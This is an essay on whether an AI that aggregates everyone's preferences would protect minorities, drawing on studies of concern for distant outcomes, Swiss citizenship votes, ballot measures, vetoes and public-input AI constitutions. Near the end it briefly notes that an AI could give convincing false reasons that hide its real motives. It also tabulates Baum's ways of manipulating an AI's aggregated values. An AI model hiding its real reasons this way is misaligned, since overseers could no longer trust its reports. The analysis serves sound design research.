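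Easygoers have some reason to allow the sale because they receive the proceeds, but the low price that makes the purchase possible also means they lose little by forbidding it. Suppose 10,000 people include one bodhisattva and one rival, who together pay 10 nearby units for all the distant galaxies. Each of the other 9,998 people receives about a thousandth of a unit. Anyone who would give up more than that to prevent the buyers' plans would vote to stop the sale, even if the plans would never affect them. The buyers could offer more, but they would have to pay every voter whose support they needed, and the distant galaxies would no longer be cheap.

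Easygoers who didn't care would take the thousandth of a unit. But a solid majority like the 75, whose preferences for distant resources are linear, would have no reason to hold an auction, because it could vote itself all 100 units without giving anything in return.

A rule that guaranteed every sale would be dangerous too. Some buyers might want a galaxy to create people and hurt them, and an auction would sell it to them if they paid enough. Most people would want to forbid that, and the 25 who object to cruel farms would surely agree. They would need the majority to have the power to block such a sale, and would have to hope it never used that power against them.

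## How much people care about distant outcomes

*Distant outcomes* are events far from a person in space, time or social connection, which the person will never experience. Kosoy's case for private utopias depends on most people caring little about what happens far from them, whatever they claim when they consider it in the abstract. She said she didn't mean physical distance, but gave no exact definition. A majority that never thinks about distant galaxies has little reason to stop a minority from buying them, and will probably leave a remote community alone.

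If Kosoy is right, separation and trade cost the majority almost nothing. If she is wrong, nosy preferences will follow minorities wherever they go.

Her example seems to conflict with her premise, because a majority disgusted enough by gay sex to want none of it anywhere do care about what people far away do. Her premise can still hold if their disgust is weak compared with what they want for their own lives, or if it fades once they have to give something up to act on it.

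Even very weak disgust can lead to a ban if enough people share it. A vote counts weak and strong preferences equally, and adding up preferences by strength still lets a large enough crowd outweigh a small group. If 4 billion people objected to gay sex among 1,000 men on a remote island, adding up preferences would prevent a ban only if each objector minded less than a four-millionth as much as an islander valued his freedom. No survey could measure a preference that small. Under Kosoy's two-stage bargaining, a ban would at least need the islanders' agreement.

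### Three separate claims

The premise is hard to test because it can mean three different things:

- *Indifference to distant welfare*: people give little weight to how well distant people and animals fare.
- *Indifference to distant wrongdoing*: people give little weight to distant conduct that they think is wrong, whether or not it hurts anyone.
- *Modest wants*: people need only modest resources to get nearly everything they want.

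How much people care about distant welfare, how much they care about distant wrongdoing, and how many resources they want can vary independently. A man who never gives to famine relief may still want his government to punish blasphemers abroad, so he is indifferent to distant welfare but not to distant wrongdoing. A nurse may want a small flat for herself and enough food for every child alive. Her wants would take only a tiny share of a galaxy's resources, but she cares a great deal about distant welfare. Someone who wants a million planets full of copies of himself may not care at all what other people do or suffer.

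The 25 who want to keep their custom need other people to be indifferent to distant wrongdoing, but animals on a remote farm need people to care about distant welfare. People who want to buy galaxies cheaply, as in the auction model, need nearly everyone else to want little.

### Larger numbers of victims

William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group was told the money would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Someone who valued every bird equally and would pay $80 to save 2,000 would pay $8,000 to save 200,000.

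A limit on what people could spare might explain why the last group stopped at $88, but not why the first group would spend about as much on a hundredth as many birds. The oil company Exxon had an interest in the result. It paid for the research after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, when it expected to be in court over the value of the damage.

According to *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, which reviews earlier research, images and stories affect people's feelings, but numbers hardly do. For example, someone may picture one oil-covered bird and pay to relieve the distress they feel.

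Results from later experiments conflict on how general this is. In *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors*, people who saw one suffering sea turtle gave an average of $2.90, and those who saw seven gave $1.86, but only 60 people took part. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* repeated, with over 1,000 people, an experiment on compassion for children. Participants felt more compassion for a group of children than for one child, the opposite of the original result. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and the results of their main analysis were ambiguous.

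If the bird result is roughly right, it is better evidence for modest wants than for indifference. People offered about $80 for birds they would never see, but they didn't seem to care much more when the number of birds was larger. Most people might therefore be content with one distant nature reserve, which would help someone who wants to buy galaxies. But if disgust is also insensitive to scale, the 25 have a problem, because a single believer practising the custom on a remote moon could bother the 75 as much as a whole city would.

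### Lives in the future

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked about 3,000 American households to choose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, one saving lives now and the other later. For the median respondent, saving one life today was worth as much as saving 2.3 lives in five years, 6 in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. When the choice was between saving 100 lives now and 7,000 in a century, 47 per cent chose the 100.

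These ratios are steep, but the discounting slows with time. If people kept discounting at the five-year rate, one life today would be worth about 17 million lives a century from now. It is therefore very hard to guess from these answers how people would value lives a million years away.

In the Washington survey, 31 per cent of those who always chose the present said technology would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said the future was uncertain. Neither reason implies that future people matter less, and a powerful AI that could guarantee the results would remove both. Another 32 per cent said one should live day by day, which is closer to what Kosoy has in mind. At the other extreme, about 10 per cent of respondents chose the future programme even when it saved fewer lives.

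Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, put different versions to 401 people and got widely varying answers. Many versions elicited no preference for people alive now over future generations.

In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024), participants read about a woman who breaks her ankle while jogging, either in the present or 25 years later. They expected her to feel about as much pain in both cases, but felt less distressed when the accident was in the future. In a larger experiment, 2,448 participants could each give up to $20 to a clean-air charity. They gave an average of $10.50 when the charity would help people now and $9.89 when it would help people in 200 years.

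That is a gap of 6 per cent over two centuries, while Cropper and colleagues found a ratio of 45 to 1 over one century. Part of the explanation is surely that each of Coleman and DeSteno's donors saw only one version of the charity, so they never had to choose between the present and the future. In another experiment, Coleman and DeSteno asked people to choose between treating three people now and 300 in 50 years, and the answers leaned towards treating the three now.

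People seem to keep caring fairly well about distant people until that concern competes with something nearby. The same might be true of nosy preferences, which are preferences about how other people live. If an AI could end a distant custom without the majority giving anything up, nothing would compete with the majority's dislike of that custom.

The donations also cost participants very little. Coleman and DeSteno carried out the decisions of only five of the 2,868 recruits, chosen at random, so the $20 was worth about 3.5 cents to each recruit on average. Even people who only pretended to care could therefore afford to give generously.

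### What people say they owe future generations

*Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans how many future generations, of 25 years each, people and governments should consider when making decisions. It also asked them to rate, from 0 to 3, their moral concern for each of the next 50 generations. About a fifth of participants were impartial, meaning their concern didn't fall for more distant generations.

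| Participants | Generations people should consider | Generations governments should consider | Generations with average concern above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| The impartial fifth | 19 | 14 | All 50 |

These high numbers may overstate how much people care about distant outcomes. The questions about decisions began by telling participants that protecting the world for future generations is a universal value that most people share, which makes a low answer embarrassing. When participants had 100 points of concern to divide among all the generations, they gave more than half to the present one.

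In two newer surveys of 1,000 American adults in total, one group described their own views and another guessed the average American's. The researchers reported in The Conversation (2026) that people in the first group said their moral concern reached about 28 generations, or 700 years, while the second group guessed 21 generations. They conclude that Americans underestimate how far each other's concern extends. Kosoy could reply that people exaggerate their own concern and are more honest about other people's. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, because nobody had to give anything up.

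Opinion on climate change is similarly hard to interpret. In Ipsos' *People and Climate Change 2025* (2025), 64 per cent of people across 32 countries agreed that individuals who don't act are failing future generations, and agreement had fallen in every country since 2021. The decline might reflect less concern, or a growing belief that governments are responsible for acting. Even people who care may oppose a policy if they don't trust the government to carry it out. The Good Lobby's *How much are we willing to sacrifice to protect future generations interests* (2024) describes a Swedish study of how political trust affects attitudes to climate and debt policies.

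None of these surveys covers anything as remote as the resources in the auction model. Light takes about 2.5 million years, or 100,000 generations, to reach the Andromeda galaxy. The impartial fifth still matter for that model. Impartial concern isn't the same as wanting endless resources, but if half of this group came to want distant galaxies for incompatible purposes, one person in ten would be a rival and a rare view would get very little.

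Concern also falls with other kinds of distance. Law and colleagues cite many studies in which people empathise more with those who are socially or geographically closer, and help them more. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* (2025) describes giving less weight to distant consequences as a well-known human trait. But Coleman and DeSteno note evidence that extra distance matters less when something is already far away. Moving a minority from the next street to another country might calm its opponents considerably, with very little further effect from moving it to another galaxy.

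### Disapproval at a distance

Nearly all of this research is about concern for other people's welfare, so it may not show how strongly people object to strangers' behavior. Someone who has little sympathy for a stranger with a broken ankle may still be furious about a stranger's sex life.

Experiments on third-party punishment give some evidence that people will pay to act on such anger. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) gave one player 100 points to share with a second player who had none. A third player, the observer, had 50 points and could spend some to punish the first player, who lost three points for every point spent. Almost two thirds of observers paid to punish someone who shared less than half, even though the unfairness hadn't cost them anything and they would never meet the people involved.

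But Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2007) found that people punish more when others will find out about it, which supports Kosoy's suspicion that some moral concern is for show. Fehr and Fischbacher's game also had a real victim, whereas the 75 object to a custom that harms none of them. People's willingness to punish unfairness is weak evidence of how much the 75 would give up to stop the custom.

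There is stronger evidence from history of how people act when the victims are far away. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for about 60 years. Most British taxpayers never saw a slave ship. Kaufmann and Pape attribute much of this effort to a religious movement with a pivotal position in Parliament, so the campaign shows that a determined minority can commit a whole country to stopping something far away, not what the average taxpayer would have chosen to pay.

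Laws about private sex come closer to Kosoy's example. In 1986, the US Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy in the case of Michael Hardwick, whom a police officer had arrested in his own bedroom. The Court accepted the presumed moral beliefs of Georgia's majority as enough reason for the law, and reversed its position in 2003. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Bill of 2009 would also have applied to Ugandans' conduct abroad.

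Defenders of Kosoy's premise can point out that American police rarely enforced such laws against couples at home. Voters may have wanted the ban, but not enough to pay for searches of bedrooms. Many supporters also believed that gay sex harmed families or the nation, so they might not have minded it on another planet. These replies are reasonable, but an AI could make enforcement almost free. Voters' preference would then only need to be strong enough to support the ban, as it was in Georgia.

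### Reflection, wealth and AI advice

Even if most people are indifferent to distant outcomes today, they might come to care about them. An AI that follows what people would want if they knew more, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), has to predict any such change.

Short exercises increase concern for future people. Law and colleagues asked some participants to imagine picking up broken glass on a hiking trail so that nobody would get hurt, then to reflect on arguments that future people matter. Their concern for future generations was about a third of a standard deviation higher than other participants'. Syropoulos (2025), in *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries*, reports that similar exercises can widen moral concern. In Coleman and DeSteno's last experiment, spending 30 seconds imagining Mary's face and the sounds she made raised empathy for her in 200 years' time to the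 present-day level.

Picturing something distant vividly could just as easily strengthen disgust. None of these experiments asked people to picture a distant religious rite or sexual practice they disliked. A majority that reflected for longer might become more tolerant, or it might start to object to something it had never thought about.

Extra concern for distant people may also reduce concern for people nearby. When Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) had participants divide a fixed amount of concern, appeals on behalf of future generations led them to give less of it to members of their own group.

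Greater wealth would remove some of the immediate worries that compete with distant ones for people's attention. According to Ipsos' *Earth Day 2026* (2026), climate change ranks only about 11th among people's present worries, behind inflation, crime and unemployment, but first among global risks for the next five to ten years. People who no longer had to worry about prices and jobs might do more about remote problems. They could also do more to interfere in other people's lives. For example, a man who wouldn't skip a meal to stop a rite on another continent might willingly give up a planet he has no use for to do so.

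AI advisers could push people's values in whatever direction someone chose. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cites an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people talked briefly with a chatbot instructed to persuade them that harming digital humans would be as bad as harming ordinary ones. Their moral concern for digital humans rose significantly. A chatbot instructed to make people hate a minority's custom might also succeed. Wei Dai worries about what will happen when everyone uses AI advisers to compete for status, which includes competing to seem moral.

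Forethought suggests that people reflect better when equals disagree with them than when flatterers, human or AI, surround them. It also imagines some people asking an AI to build the strongest case for every known value system, which could bring a good argument with very few supporters to their attention. This might help the 25 if the 75 were willing to listen. It could also convince easygoers that distant galaxies matter, which would make them rival bidders.

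### Victims without defenders

Indifference to distant outcomes would leave the 25 in peace, but it would also leave distant victims without anyone to defend them. In the version with cruel farms, each of the 25 loses 10 points from the cruelty and each of the 75 would lose 1 by ending it. Suppose the farms move far away and the objectors come to care only a fraction k as much, so that each of them now loses 10 × k. Adding up everyone's losses closes the farms only if

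25 × 10 × k > 75,

which means that k has to be above 0.3. Bargaining works down to a lower level of concern. The 75 need slightly more than 1 distant unit in compensation and the 25 would give up fewer than 10 × k, so a deal is possible as long as k is above 0.1. Below that, the farms stay open under either method, even though the animals suffer exactly as much as before.

The 75's dislike of the custom would fade with distance in the same way, from 1 point each to k. If this tempted designers to ignore all distant preferences, or to encourage people not to have them, the animals would lose their only defenders. So would artificial people whom somebody creates in order to hurt them. The 25 would gain nothing when the society adds up losses, because the custom is already safe in that case.

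Minorities and victims would be much better off if people ignored harmless distant conduct but still cared about distant suffering. The evidence doesn't show that most people make this distinction. The campaign against the slave trade and the laws against sodomy were both popular with people who believed they were opposing a grave wrong.

### Experiments that would settle the matter

A good way to test how much people care about distant outcomes would be to give them real money and let them spend it to change behavior they will never observe. For example, researchers could find a stranger abroad who is about to eat a pork sandwich and would be equally happy with a cheese one. Participants who object to pork could pay to have the sandwich swapped. They would never meet the stranger or find out what happened, and nobody, including the researchers, would know who had paid.

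Changing one feature at a time would separate the three claims. Comparing the sandwich with a payment to prevent a stranger's pain would show whether people care more about distant wrongdoing or distant welfare. Offering to spare 10, 1,000 or 100,000 hens from cages would show how quickly people stop wanting to spare more. Participants should also face direct trade-offs between near and distant outcomes. Each decision should take effect, because a donation that costs 3.5 cents on average is very weak evidence.

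Researchers could also offer a free alternative, such as a filter that removes all news of the practice from the participant's phone. Participants who take the filter and keep the money mainly wanted not to know, so a private utopia would satisfy them. Those who still pay to stop the practice have a nosy preference that distance will not remove.

To test whether reflection changes people's choices, researchers could repeat the experiment months later, after some participants had talked to AI advisers arguing for tolerance and others to advisers arguing for a ban. If most participants refused to pay even a few cents at every stage, Kosoy's premise would seem fairly likely to hold. If a tenth of participants kept paying, a worldwide vote might still protect the minority, but an AI that added up preferences could have to count those of hundreds of millions of people who wanted it to interfere.

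## Whether limits on majorities work in practice

If many people would interfere with a minority's way of life when they lose nothing by it, the minority needs limits that hold even when the majority objects. Elected councils, courts, vetoes and power-sharing have served as such limits. Their record is mixed, and it is usually hard to know what would have happened without them. The clearest evidence comes from Switzerland, where many towns used to vote on whether individual neighbours could become citizens.

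### Swiss towns and citizenship

An immigrant who wanted a Swiss passport had to live in the country for at least 12 years, pass background checks and an interview, and then win a vote in their municipality. In the early 1990s, citizens voted on applicants in about 79 per cent of municipalities, usually by a show of hands at an assembly. In a few places, people read a leaflet about each applicant and voted by secret ballot. Elected councils decided in most of the remaining municipalities.

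In 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship applications were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever rejected them had to give reasons, which voters in a secret ballot don't do. Further rulings and new cantonal laws then made most municipal assemblies give up the decision as well, and about 600 municipalities had to hand it to their councils.

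*Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2019) used this change as a natural experiment. It followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and compared the share of eligible foreigners each one naturalised per year before and after the switch. This rate averaged 2 per cent under popular votes, and the switch raised it by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 60 per cent.

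Better applicants can't explain the jump, because applications took three to five years and nobody could have timed theirs to reach a council. The towns that switched had also shown no unusual trend in the five years before. Hainmueller and Hangartner also checked people married to Swiss citizens, whose applications go to a federal office instead of the town. Their naturalisation rate didn't change when the towns switched.

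Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained the most, while those from Italy, Spain and Portugal gained little or nothing. The switch made a large difference in towns where many people voted for the Swiss People's Party, the main anti-immigration party, and almost none where few did. This fits earlier evidence from the secret ballots. Hainmueller and Hangartner's *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013) found that country of origin affected the result more than anything else about an applicant, and that language skills hardly mattered.

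Hainmueller and Hangartner think the switch from voters to councils mattered mainly because councillors had to justify a rejection and a court could check the justification. Of the 37 town secretaries who discussed possible causes in interviews, 25 said this duty played a major role. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, councils also naturalised about 40 per cent more people after a year with many successful appeals than after a year with few. Successful appeals had no measurable effect where citizens still voted, although only 35 municipalities provide that comparison. Hainmueller and Hangartner doubt that councillors were more tolerant than voters, because the same voters elected the councils, and a gap in tolerance wouldn't explain why the switch mattered most in the most hostile towns.

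The study compares popular votes with councils that answer to courts, so it doesn't show how councils would behave without courts. It still suggests a test for AI designs, which is whether anyone has to give reasons for restricting a minority. If a system reads everyone's preferences and acts on the total, nobody has to, much like in a secret ballot. Designers could instead require a reason for every restriction and let an outsider check it. But the outsider would need to know which reasons are acceptable. Swiss law already prohibited rejecting people for their origin or religion, and the new procedure made that rule harder to ignore.

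### American ballot measures

In many American states, citizens can put a law to a popular vote. *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (Gamble, 1997) examined more than three decades of these votes on housing and public accommodation, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three quarters of the citizen initiatives that restricted civil rights, compared with a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

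Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, replied that this was a skewed sample of what people vote on. They used exit polls on 51 California measures between 1978 and 2000 to find how often individual voters were on the winning side. The table gives their estimates for voters who were otherwise typical.

| Voters | All measures | Issues that minorities called most important | Measures aimed at minorities |
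|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 59% | 71% |
| Black | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Asian American | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Latino | 59% | 52% | 40% |

Hajnal and colleagues concluded that direct democracy had little overall bias against minorities. They found that only eight of 128 measures since 1970 directly targeted racial or ethnic groups. They had polling data on six of those eight, and Latinos regularly lost on them.

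The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Gamble looked at how often proposals that restrict somebody's rights pass. Hajnal and colleagues looked at how often members of a minority get the result they voted for. Suppose the 100 people in the example hold 20 votes. The 25 agree with the 75 on 19 of them, about matters like roads and schools, and the other bans the custom. The 25 get the result they voted for 95 per cent of the time, even though the one proposal to restrict their rights passed.

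Counting wins also gives a vote on a road the same weight as a vote on a religion. Hajnal and colleagues tried to correct for this by looking separately at the issues minorities said they cared about most, but those were broad subjects such as education and crime. Gamble's figure is more relevant to a group with one practice to defend, while the California results are fairly reassuring for a group that mainly wants its share of ordinary public spending.

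These results are less reassuring about a solid majority like the 75. On the average ballot measure, only 61 per cent of white voters were on the same side, so other voters could often decide the result. Even on the measures aimed at minorities, the figure was only 63 per cent. Minorities in California won so often because white voters disagreed with each other and often agreed with minority voters, as Madison hoped would happen in a large republic.

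Neither side in this dispute could show what legislatures would have done with the same questions. Hainmueller and Hangartner quote the economist John Matsusaka's reminder that legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South. The Swiss study is valuable partly because it compares decisions made by popular vote with those made by legislatures. The win rates are also limited because they cover only measures that reached the ballot. In *How California uses the initiative process to restrict civil rights*, Dyck and Lascher found just one California initiative that aimed to expand civil rights, and it lost.

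Popular votes don't always hurt minorities. *How minorities fare under referendums* (Bochsler and Hug, 2015) argues that referendums move policy towards what voters prefer, which may mean more or less protection for minorities. *Majority tyranny due to popular votes?* (Vatter and Danaci, 2010) found that the effect of Swiss popular votes depended heavily on how well integrated a minority was and whether people saw its members as outsiders. Well-liked minorities can do well in a popular vote, but they need protection least.

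### Courts

Courts sometimes overturn measures that voters have approved. In 1994 California voters passed Proposition 187, which denied most public services to illegal immigrants. About 23 per cent of Latino voters and 63 per cent of white voters supported it, but courts later overturned it.

A majority can also overrule a court if it can amend the constitution. California's supreme court allowed same-sex marriage in May 2008, and voters amended the state constitution to end it that November. Donovan (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities*, describes a recurring backlash in which voters repeal what minorities have won in legislatures and courts. A ballot measure about a minority's rights makes that minority the subject of the campaign, whereas a candidate's election involves many issues. Donovan argues that the 2004 campaigns against same-sex marriage could make people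 less sympathetic to gay people in general. Murray and Shaw (2026) describe sixty years of attempts to use direct democracy to reverse the gains of the civil rights movement.

Judges may share the majority's fears. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Courts also depend on others to carry out their decisions. When the Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, Georgia ignored the ruling, and within a few years the federal government drove most of the Cherokee west.

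The Swiss study weakens Waldron's objection that judicial review only replaces a large majority with a small one. Judges didn't decide most citizenship applications. Councils treated applicants better because a judge might review their decisions, but the councils could still reject anyone for a permitted reason.

### Vetoes and power-sharing

A veto lets a minority stop a decision without persuading a judge. French speakers make up roughly 40 per cent of Belgium's population, and in 2010 Dutch-speaking parties had the votes to split an electoral district around Brussels. The split would have stopped French speakers in the Flemish suburbs from voting for French-speaking parties in the capital. French-speaking members of parliament suspended the bill using the "alarm bell" procedure, which requires three quarters of a language group to declare that a bill would seriously damage relations between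 the communities.

The parties split the district in 2012 as part of a much larger agreement. Voters in six suburbs kept the right to vote for Brussels candidates, and Brussels received more money. The veto had turned a vote that French speakers would have lost into a negotiation, much as a better disagreement point would for the 25. But the dispute was also one of the main obstacles to forming a government after the 2010 election, which took Belgium 541 days.

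In the United States, a veto protected white supremacy. Senators can hold up a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. The House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and Southern senators blocked all three. These senators represented a minority of the country, but they used their power to keep the federal government from protecting a much more vulnerable minority.

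This is why Levitsky, in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, argues for only minimal limits on majorities. Democracies should protect individual rights and fair political competition from majorities, but special protections for powerful minorities are much harder to justify. The distinction seems right, although someone has to decide which minorities are powerful. If the 25 had a veto over how to use every distant galaxy, the 75 could call them a privileged group.

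Power-sharing guarantees named groups a place in government, but it can leave out everyone else. Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement shared power between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Thirty members of its Assembly could require a proposal to win substantial support from both sides. In November 2015 the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage by 53 to 52, and the Democratic Unionist Party used this rule to block it. A rule meant to protect two religious and national communities had kept gay couples from both communities from marrying. The British parliament later legalized same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland.

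The largest unionist and nationalist parties could also each bring down the government by leaving it, and Northern Ireland had no working executive from 2017 to 2020 or from 2022 to 2024. People may reasonably accept this to end a violent conflict. But a veto favours people who prefer what happens when no decision is made, so it does little for those who want cruel farms closed. The same is true of the extra check on legislation that Fallon defends.

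Requiring more than a simple majority has the same drawback. Hajnal and Louch point out in *Are There Winners and Losers* that a higher threshold for initiatives would help minorities block measures but make it harder for them to pass their own. Even a two-thirds requirement wouldn't protect the custom, since the 75 have three quarters of the votes.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have tried several ways of consulting people about how their systems should behave. The most detailed experiment was Collective Constitutional AI, by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked members of the public to supply the list.

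The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the national population on age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it on race, and they left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training couldn't meet, 275 statements remained.

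The researchers built the public constitution from the statements with the broadest support, adding them until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The public constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories tested, including disability.

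Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. When *C3AI* (2025) reviewed the field, nobody had yet tested how far such a model obeys any particular principle. Huang's team also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflict, and a minority's protection would often depend on that decision.

*Collective alignment* describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their choices. OpenAI then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI changed some of the document where they didn't. This method can reveal conflicts between a company's rules and widely held opinions, but it is less likely to help people with unusual views. OpenAI's staff also still decided what to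 change.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements to help small groups find agreement. Several thousand people in Britain took part, in groups of about five. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted several group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule based on head-to-head majorities picked one. People then criticised the winning draft, and the system wrote new versions.

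Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position, so minorities got a hearing they wouldn't get in a ballot. But a member of a minority that makes up a quarter of the population will often be alone in a group of five, and the other four can outvote them on every draft. Views may also converge because the lone dissenter gives way.

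These projects have had little formal power over the companies that ran them. Anthropic took one principle, on respecting disability rights, from its experiment and used it in training its Claude 3 models in 2024. The much longer constitution it published in January 2026 was mainly the work of its own staff. Disabled people gained from the disability rights principle because most other participants agreed with them.

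### Group-aware consensus

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the public constitution is itself a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose govern everyone. Huang and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a measure called *group-aware consensus*. Software first sorts participants into groups according to how they vote. A statement's score is then the share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together:

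score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

This is the chance that people drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree. The table applies it to groups of 75 and 25.

| Statement | Agreement among the 75 | Agreement among the 25 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular mainly with the majority | 90% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.18 |
| Moderately popular with both groups | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |
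| The AI should ban the custom | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0 |
| The AI should protect the custom | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0 |

A simple count ranks the first statement above the second. Group-aware consensus reverses the order because the smaller group's opposition lowers the first statement's score. The experiment's cut-off for inclusion was 0.723, so neither statement would have entered the constitution. With two groups, a statement needed about 85 per cent support in each, or 72.3 per cent in one if everyone in the other agreed.

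This strongly protects against a majority writing its dislikes into the constitution, but it removes the minority's own values just as effectively. The bottom two rows both score zero, so the constitution would contain nothing about the custom, and whether the custom survived would depend on what the AI did without instructions. Likewise, if the 75 want the cruel farms and the 25 don't, every statement about the farms drops out and the farms stay open.

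More general principles might still pass. Suppose 80 per cent of the 75 and 95 per cent of the 25 agree that people should be free to follow their own traditions. The score is 0.76, which is enough. But the AI would still have to decide whether the principle covers this custom, and the 75 may have had something else in mind when they agreed to it.

The results suggest that this filter does produce a blander model. On questions from opinion surveys, the publicly trained model's answers were slightly less like those of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. That may suit a chatbot, but an AI that allocates resources can't decline to choose, since leaving them unused is also a choice.

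The protection also depends on how the software draws the groups, and in the experiment it found only two. Suppose a small faith makes up 5 per cent of each group and all its members oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the statement passes easily. A minority spread evenly across both groups would need to be about 15 per cent of the population to block a statement. If the software treated the faith as a third group, its unanimous opposition would reduce the score to zero. But drawing more groups also makes agreement harder for everyone. Support of 85 per cent in each of three groups gives a score of only 0.61.

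Ordinary AI training can also lose minority views. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, point out that developers often treat disagreement between annotators as noise and discard the examples people disagree about. Tests of the finished model then average over everyone, so a model whose answers suit most people can repeatedly fail one community without its score dropping much. Bao and colleagues want developers to keep these disagreements visible and decide openly how to handle them, which would at least show when a minority had lost.

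### From towns to a powerful AI

The Swiss result probably applies to some other cases where people decide about an unpopular group. Surveys suggest that the Swiss are less hostile to immigrants than people in many other countries. Hainmueller and Hangartner also note that the Swiss voters were judging individuals, whom people usually judge more kindly than groups. They therefore think popular votes might do more harm elsewhere, but they would rather see the study repeated than rely on this argument.

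Applying this to a powerful AI is much more speculative. The councils changed their behaviour because a court could reverse their decisions and they would face more applications the following year. An AI that made one permanent decision about the distant galaxies would never face a second case. Reviewers would have to rule before it acted and have the power to stop it. If the AI obeyed the majority and was stronger than everyone else, a ruling in favour of the 25 might have no more effect than the one in favour of the Cherokee.

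An AI could also enforce limits more reliably than people do, since a town can find excuses for ignoring a court. An AI built to respect a limit could apply it the same way everywhere. It could give a written reason for every decision that affects a minority, and a reviewer could check millions of these reasons for signs that religion or origin had influenced the result. But the stated reasons might not be the real ones. Swiss councillors could hide their motives too, although an AI could invent a convincing excuse for every applicant more quickly.

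The public-input projects are weaker evidence about high-stakes decisions. Participants in the Anthropic experiment agreed about most statements, but they were mainly discussing how a chatbot should talk. People give up very little by agreeing that a chatbot should be honest and respectful. They would probably agree much less about closing farms, permitting a hated rite or giving away a galaxy, and would have far more reason to vote strategically. A better test would give a group like the 75 something real to lose, let it change the rules, and check whether the protections for the others survived.

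## Who is counted and whether protection lasts

In the 100-person example, only those 100 people count. The pigs on the cruel farms and the people's unborn grandchildren have no vote, no share of the distant units and no seat in a negotiation. *Standing* means being among those whose preferences or interests the aggregation rule counts. Every protection described so far depends on standing, since a veto is useless to a group that the constitution doesn't recognise.

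Standing is the first of Baum's three design choices, followed by *measurement* (finding out what each member values) and *aggregation* (combining the results). Measurement can change the outcome as much as standing does. For example, if an environmentalist likes driving fast, a self-driving car that learns by watching her will speed, while one that asks her how she thinks she should drive will save energy. Either car could be said to follow her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, which found rates from −6 per cent (a later benefit is worth more than an early one) to infinity (a later benefit is worth nothing).

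*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to exploit each of these decisions. Baum defines manipulation as any action that shifts society's combined values in favour of whoever takes it, so honest persuasion counts too. The table gives his main examples.

| Decision | Manipulating the design | Manipulating a finished system |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
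| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None (Baum treats this as part of the design) |

Gerrymandering means drawing voting districts to benefit one side. Suppose the 100 people elect five councillors from districts of 20. The 25 win two seats if the boundaries put 11 of them in each of two districts, and none if they are spread evenly across all five. Individuals can also misreport their values, as the lawyers in Kosoy's bargaining would.

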